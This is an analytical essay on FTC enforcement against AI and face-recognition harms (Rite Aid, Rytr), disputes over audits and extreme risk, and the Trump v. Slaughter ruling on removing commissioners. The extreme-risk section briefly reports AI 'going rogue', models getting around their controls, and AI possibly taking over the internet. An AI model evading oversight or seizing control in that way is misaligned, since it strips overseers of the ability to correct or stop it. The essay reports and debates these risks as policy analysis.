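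The evidence of racial bias was more indirect. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also more likely to have low similarity scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. The FTC could not give false-match rates by group because Rite Aid had never measured them. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* called this the first Section 5 case based on alleged algorithmic bias. That describes the allegations accurately, but the formal charge was broader and covered the failure to protect customers in general from false matches.

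Rite Aid denied the face recognition allegations. It told The Record that it had run a pilot program in a limited number of stores and ended it before the FTC began investigating. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent.

The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. According to the FTC, the company would have to notify people when it enrolled them in any similar system or acted against them, answer complaints in writing, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. Bedoya told Hendrix that Rite Aid would also have to test for bias before using such a system and every year afterwards, checking combinations of traits such as age, sex and race. A system that works equally well for men and women overall, and for Black and white people overall, can still fail older Black women. These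 duties resemble the Blueprint's recommendations, but they were legally binding on Rite Aid.

In his statement on the case, Bedoya called the settlement "a strong baseline for what an algorithmic fairness program should look like". He told Hendrix that the FTC could not pursue every harm and that its funding was a fraction of what comparable countries spent. He hoped that other companies would read the order and change their systems without being sued. They had reason to take the order seriously, although it did not bind them. The 3–0 vote did not show bipartisan support, because all three commissioners were Democrats and the other two seats were vacant. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so it will never run the testing program that was supposed to follow the ban.

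### Model deletion

The settlement also required Rite Aid to delete its customers' pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct others who held either to do the same. The FTC uses model deletion, the requirement to delete the algorithms, because a company that trains a model on data it had no right to use could otherwise erase the data and still keep most of the benefit.

In an earlier case, for example, the FTC alleged that the photo-storage company Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement made Everalbum destroy the photos and also the models and algorithms it had built with them, because it could otherwise have kept selling the technology.

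The FTC used model deletion in its Everalbum settlement before Khan became chair and before the AI Now researchers arrived. The commission announced that settlement in January 2021 and made it final in May, although its 2025 list of AI work since June 2021 includes the case. Khan's commission used model deletion more often. The FTC's *Technology is at an Inflection Point* (2025) names orders against Avast, Edmodo, the camera company Ring, Amazon's Alexa, and Kurbo, a diet app owned by WeightWatchers. Bedoya said the Alexa settlement made clear that needing to train a model was no excuse for breaking privacy law.

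None of those orders involved a large general-purpose language model. Deleting one would be a much harsher penalty, because the model might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and the unlawful data might be a tiny part of its training data. A court might well find that penalty disproportionate.

### Rytr and the charge of overreach

The FTC could point to people hurt by the system in the Rite Aid case, but not in its case against Rytr, a small company selling an AI writing assistant. The assistant had more than 40 uses, from essays to song lyrics, including writing customer reviews. A user could type little more than the name of a product, such as a dog shampoo, and get a detailed review recounting experiences that nobody had described.

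The commission published its complaint against Rytr on 25 September 2024, as part of a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. It charged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others, an old doctrine under which a supplier can be liable for a fraud that its product makes possible. It also charged Rytr with unfairness, alleging that the review tool had almost no legitimate use and was likely to flood the market with fake reviews that shoppers could not tell from real ones. Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and agreed to stop offering any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose.

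Ferguson and Holyoak voted against the case, so the majority needed Bedoya's vote. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that Rytr itself had not deceived anyone. People could use its tool to draft an honest review or a false one, and he thought the majority's reasoning would also apply to the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones. He warned that it risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". According to GALA's *As FTC Begins Grappling with AI Issues, Sweep Signals Differing Approaches*, Holyoak argued that the complaint did not allege that anyone had posted one of the reviews, and ignored the value of a first draft that an honest customer could edit. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also objected to using settlements to advance claims that a court would probably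 reject. A small company may find it cheaper to give up one feature than to fight the government, which leaves the legal theory untested.

The majority's best answer came from Rytr's own records. In a letter reported by MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*, the FTC called the case "narrowly focused" and pointed out that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. It is hard to think of an honest reason for one customer to need that many. Consumer Reports (2024) supported the settlement because it considered misleading reviews the most likely use of the service. The order also did not restrict Rytr's other tools, so Ferguson exaggerated when he wrote that the majority had treated a generative AI tool as "categorically illegal".

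Even so, the dissenters had the better legal argument. The 24 accounts suggest that some customers were misusing the tool, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew this, or that any shopper had read a false review. The commission could have investigated those accounts and built a narrower case on what it found. Instead, it relied on the claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use, while acknowledging that users could edit the text it generated.

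The commission issued the final Rytr order on 16 December 2024 and announced it two days later. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, directed the FTC to review past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner listed on the decision, set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025 in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. This was the agency's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

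Ferguson and Meador accepted that a supplier can be liable if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. They found that the complaint described none of these. They also found no adequate allegation of likely injury, which by itself defeated the unfairness charge. Rytr consented to the decision, so nobody argued for keeping the order. The FTC had now reached opposite conclusions about the same complaint, and no court had ruled on it.

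Despite the reversal, the FTC still held that existing law covers AI. Ferguson had voted for another case in the same group, against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". When he and Meador set aside the Rytr order, they cited the DoNotPay case as an example of enforcement the FTC would continue.

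## Disputes over audits, extreme risks and control of the FTC

### Safeguards or limits on corporate power

Ferguson and Holyoak thought that Khan's FTC had gone too far in the Rytr case. Several of the scholars worried more that the government would do too little, though they disagreed about what would be enough. Venkatasubramanian wanted companies to test their systems and fix the problems they found, but Whittaker, Kak and West doubted that testing could achieve much while a few companies decided what to build and whom to sell it to.

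Venkatasubramanian used drug testing as one of his models. On the day OSTP published the Blueprint, he told Brown University that patients can trust a new drug because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires rigorous testing before it can be sold. Venkatasubramanian (2023), in *Remarks delivered by Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, asked a Senate committee to write independent testing of automated systems into law, for private companies as well as agencies, both before and after a system goes into use. In one of his examples, a company's AI camera system in its delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and the drivers lost bonuses as a result. The fault is clear without a theory of corporate power, and a trial on real roads would probably have exposed it.

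In remarks to a Senate forum on innovation in October 2023, Venkatasubramanian also made an economic argument for binding rules. He said executives and engineers had repeatedly told him that a company gains no advantage from safeguards if it loses business in the short term to competitors that skip them. A rule that applied to every company, he argued, would remove that disadvantage. He compared such rules to the guardrails on mountain roads in Utah, which protect drivers of cheap and expensive cars alike. Nelson likewise told senators that the Clean Air Act had encouraged carmakers to adopt catalytic converters.

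Before she joined the FTC, Whittaker had argued against relying on tests. In *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2020), she told a House committee that standards for auditing face recognition were "a step in the right direction". But she warned that if they became the only check, they could "obfuscate harm instead of mitigate it", because a vendor could use a certificate to sell a system for purposes nobody had examined.

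Her technical argument was that a test measures how a program performs on a chosen set of data, and the choice can hide failures. For years developers tested their face recognition systems on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of more than 13,000 news photographs, in which 77% of the images showed men and 81% showed light-skinned people. A program could score well on it and still fail to recognize many dark-skinned women. Adding more varied faces may improve the test, but someone has to obtain them. Whittaker cited press reports that Google had offered homeless people with darker skin $5 for their face data.

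Her other objection would apply even if the test were perfect. A Brooklyn landlord had planned to replace his tenants' key fobs with face recognition, and a more accurate system would have let him watch them more reliably. At an earlier hearing, published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she said that even "100 percent accurate AI" raised questions of power and basic freedoms when someone used it to track vulnerable people. She therefore wanted governments and businesses to stop using face recognition in sensitive areas until researchers had fully studied the risks, and wanted affected communities to have a say in whether anyone used it at all.

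In practice the two positions overlapped. Whittaker also asked Congress to require impact assessments and to apply truth-in-advertising law to AI, as the FTC later did in the DoNotPay case. Venkatasubramanian did not trust companies to assess themselves and told the forum that they should show their work to an independent authority. His comparison with drugs implies more than an audit, since the FDA can refuse to let a company sell a drug. Many audit rules give nobody that power. New York City, for example, has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its law sets no minimum score, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool unless doing so breaks another law.

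After they left the FTC, Kak and West made a broader criticism. AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) criticised how quickly audits were entering voluntary frameworks and regulations despite unresolved concerns about them. Kak and West (2023), in *2023 Landscape Confronting Tech Power*, called for "bright-line rules and structural curbs", and for abandoning popular policies that left the imbalance of power in place. A bright-line rule bans a practice outright, so a regulator does not have to prove injury case by case. A structural curb limits what a company can own or combine, for instance by stopping a cloud provider from buying a stake in the AI developers that depend on its servers.

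The weakness of this programme is that many harmful systems do not come from giant companies. Many small tenant-screening firms could sell discriminatory scores, and competition for landlords' business would not necessarily make the scores fairer. Bans can also stop useful applications. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* defended audits as a flexible way to increase transparency while allowing innovation, although its title refers to the danger that companies will use them for show.

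The Rite Aid case supports both sides. Basic testing would have exposed many of the false matches, but an accuracy test would not have addressed whether the company should be scanning shoppers' faces, or why it did so mostly in areas where white people were not the largest group. The FTC's settlement combined a five-year ban with testing duties for any later system, which seems a better model than either approach alone.

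Better evidence about what companies do after a bad audit would settle part of the dispute. If most of them repair or withdraw the product, Venkatasubramanian's approach works. If they publish the result and keep selling the product unchanged, regulators need the power to block it. But audit data can't settle whether a landlord should have an accurate record of his tenants' movements.

Venkatasubramanian shared some of the concern about concentration. He told the forum that the cost of building AI excluded "all but a few players", but his remedy was a public research resource that would give others access to computing power. Kak lost some of her faith in policymaking. She said in an article on the AI Now Institute's website that the institute had focused on government policy, but that this would fail unless people outside government built power "from below".

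### Present harms and extreme risks

At the 2019 hearing where Whittaker testified, members of Congress raised the possibility that AI could threaten humanity. Asked about machines becoming conscious, Joy Buolamwini, a researcher on algorithmic bias, replied that the question could distract from the dangers of "dumb AI", such as pedestrian detectors that miss children more often than adults. Representative Brad Sherman agreed that cars should not hit children, but said this was no reason to ignore the risk that humans would become like Neanderthals to a more intelligent successor. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, wanted the government to start measuring AI systems immediately, so that it would have institutions ready for much more powerful systems.

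The scholars who spoke about the subject in or after government mostly took Buolamwini's side. In a 2023 speech quoted by Fox News, Bedoya said "I do not see the existential threats to our society that others do". He added that the new models were unpredictable and hard to explain, which created a problem that consumer protection agencies "have never reckoned with". Venkatasubramanian told the Senate that year that AI systems were not "about to bring about the downfall of humanity". In January 2025 FTC staff wrote in a blog post that speculation about human extinction was "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns", and turned to surveillance, fraud and discrimination.

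The staff took this position partly because the FTC has to show that a practice injures consumers or is likely to, which is hard to do with a forecast of extinction. There is also a general case for starting with present harms, because the victims already exist, investigators can measure what happened to them, and much of the law is in place. A government is unlikely to control far more capable systems if it cannot make a pharmacy keep records of false matches.

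Some critics go further and accuse the industry of using extreme risks as a distraction. In a remark reproduced on fromjason.xyz, Whittaker called the AI apocalypse a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the real problem for regulators. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with the tobacco industry. He argued that cigarette makers delayed regulation by raising doubts about a proven danger, while AI companies raise so many possible future dangers that the present ones get overlooked. This may explain why some executives talk about extreme risks, but their warnings could still be true even if they benefit the companies.

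The warnings of September 2026 are harder to explain as marketing. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing development. Franzen was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

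Those who put loss of control first argue that it may be irreversible. A court can compensate a rejected tenant, and the FTC can order a company to delete a model. Neither remedy would help if people could no longer stop a system that was acting against them, so safeguards have to work before the first disaster. The size of the possible loss also matters. Someone who thinks Hubinger's figure is a hundred times too high still accepts a chance of about 0.1%, or eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

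The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can derive from a record of past extinctions. Boyan Milanov, a scientist at AI Now, argued that such predictions had no scientific basis, according to the AI Now Institute's summary of his article. The evidence is more direct for a smaller claim, that developers can lose control of their own systems. The AI Now Institute's press list includes a New York Times article from 3 September 2026 headlined "After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash".

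When a company controls how closely outsiders can examine an episode like this, the public has to rely on the company's account of what happened. Kak objected to this kind of dependence later that month and called for "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job". Such an episode does not, however, show that the bots had hostile aims or that extinction is likely.

By then, AI Now's staff were treating such incidents as failures of engineering and oversight. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, criticised AI companies for ignoring safety practices established in other industries, and West wanted a clearer account of the actual risks so that governments could reduce them. Amodei, too, wanted more outside observers at AI companies. The remaining difference on this point is largely about power, because a company can choose which observers to admit but could not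 turn away a regulator with a legal right to inspect.

Since 2023, Kak and West have changed the remedies they propose more than their priorities. That spring they argued that the FTC could already regulate AI under its existing powers, according to the AI Now Institute's press list. By 2026 Kak was asking for a new structure, but neither she nor West had adopted the view that extinction should come first. Bedoya and Venkatasubramanian made their statements in 2023, when models were far weaker, so the statements are poor evidence of what either man thinks about today's systems. Nelson's argument that rules can encourage invention applies to both kinds of risk and does not rank them. On the other side, Amodei has been worried since at least May 2023, when he signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. His call to pace development goes further than that statement.

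Independent inspectors could make the disagreement about risk more precise by publishing how often models get around their controls and whether this becomes rarer as models improve. The charge that extreme risks are a distraction is easier to check, because if it is right, lawmakers who take up those risks will neglect ordinary ones. California is a counterexample, since in September 2025 the state finalised its rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit, and the governor signed a separate law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

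### The firing of Bedoya and Slaughter

President Trump fired Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC's only remaining Democrats, on 18 March 2025. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump cited none of these reasons, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Both commissioners sued to get their jobs back. After Bedoya resigned in June, the court dismissed his claims as moot. It ruled that Slaughter could return to work, and an appeals court refused to suspend that decision. The Supreme Court suspended it in September and agreed to hear the case.

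The main precedent also concerned the FTC. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the court had ruled against President Franklin Roosevelt, who had fired a commissioner over policy differences. It held that Congress could protect commissioners from dismissal because their work resembled that of a legislature or a court. Congress later created other agencies on the same model.

On 29 June 2026 the court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion. Four other conservative justices joined it in full, and Clarence Thomas joined all but one part, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president and that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power", so the president must control it (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent”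 Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

He also argued from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner who sues a company or bans a product, so officials must be "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quoted him. This is the best argument for the ruling, and it applies equally to AI policy. The Rytr order, which extended the law in a disputed way, rested on the votes of three unelected commissioners.

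Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. They had explained their view of the law in September 2025, when they opposed the order that kept Slaughter out of office. The statute allowed removal only for cause, and the court had upheld that rule 90 years earlier in *Humphrey's*. Kagan wrote that the president could not fire a commissioner "without any reason" unless the court reversed that decision, as Good Morning America (2025) reported.

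The practical argument for protecting commissioners from removal is that they may have to investigate companies with friends in the White House. Slaughter told NPR that preserving the FTC's independence was vital, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The report also covers Trump's firing of Democrats from other agencies, including those that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products. Several of these agencies could matter for AI. For example, an employer's hiring software may break discrimination law.

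Roberts allowed for exceptions and named the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as an office that does not necessarily carry executive power. On the same day, the court ruled against the administration over its attempt to fire a Fed governor, Lisa Cook. Bomboy (2026) explained in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that this was a narrow decision about her right to argue her case. The Fed exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the reasoning, since the Fed also writes and enforces rules for banks.

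The court has settled the legal question unless it overturns its decision or the country amends the Constitution. It is less clear how much the old protection mattered in practice. The Rytr reversal is weak evidence that the FTC now takes orders. It followed a White House instruction to review past cases, but Ferguson had voted against the Rytr case a year before and would probably have set the order aside anyway. A case in which the chairman's known views conflicted with the president's interests would be a better test.

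The firings left no Democrat on the commission to dissent when the FTC reversed itself in the Rytr case. As Democrats on a Republican commission, Bedoya and Slaughter could not have blocked much, but they could have published dissents for a future majority to draw on. The dissents that Ferguson and Holyoak wrote in 2024 set out much of the reasoning that prevailed in the Rytr case a year later.

### What Ferguson's FTC kept

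Ferguson's FTC also removed some of what Khan's staff had written. WIRED reported in October 2025 that several posts about AI had disappeared from the agency's website, including the January 2025 post that set aside the risk of human extinction. Removing a staff post does not change the law, but companies use such posts to judge what the agency might pursue. At least one removal was odd, because the post discussed the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and the Trump administration had endorsed such models in July 2025.

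The Office of Technology outlasted Khan's chairmanship. WIRED found that the web address of the missing post on open-weight models now led to the office's page. But Nguyen had left, and the office's survival is weak evidence that lawyers still bring its engineers into investigations as early as she had wanted.

The agency continued to pursue false advertising cases. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said tests showed the program was 53% accurate. The agency also continued to use 6(b) studies, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Both actions dealt with present harms to consumers, as the staff post had recommended.

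Efforts against discrimination fared worse. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, the doctrine that Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had turned into a formula ten years earlier. The FTC's consumer protection chief, Christopher Mufarrige, also described a more cautious approach to regulation. He said in a speech that families understand better than government which products suit them, that markets rarely respond well to "top-down solutions", and that the commission should base its cases and rules on rigorous economic analysis. The Rite Aid complaint, which had only one sentence on costs and benefits, would probably not have met that standard.
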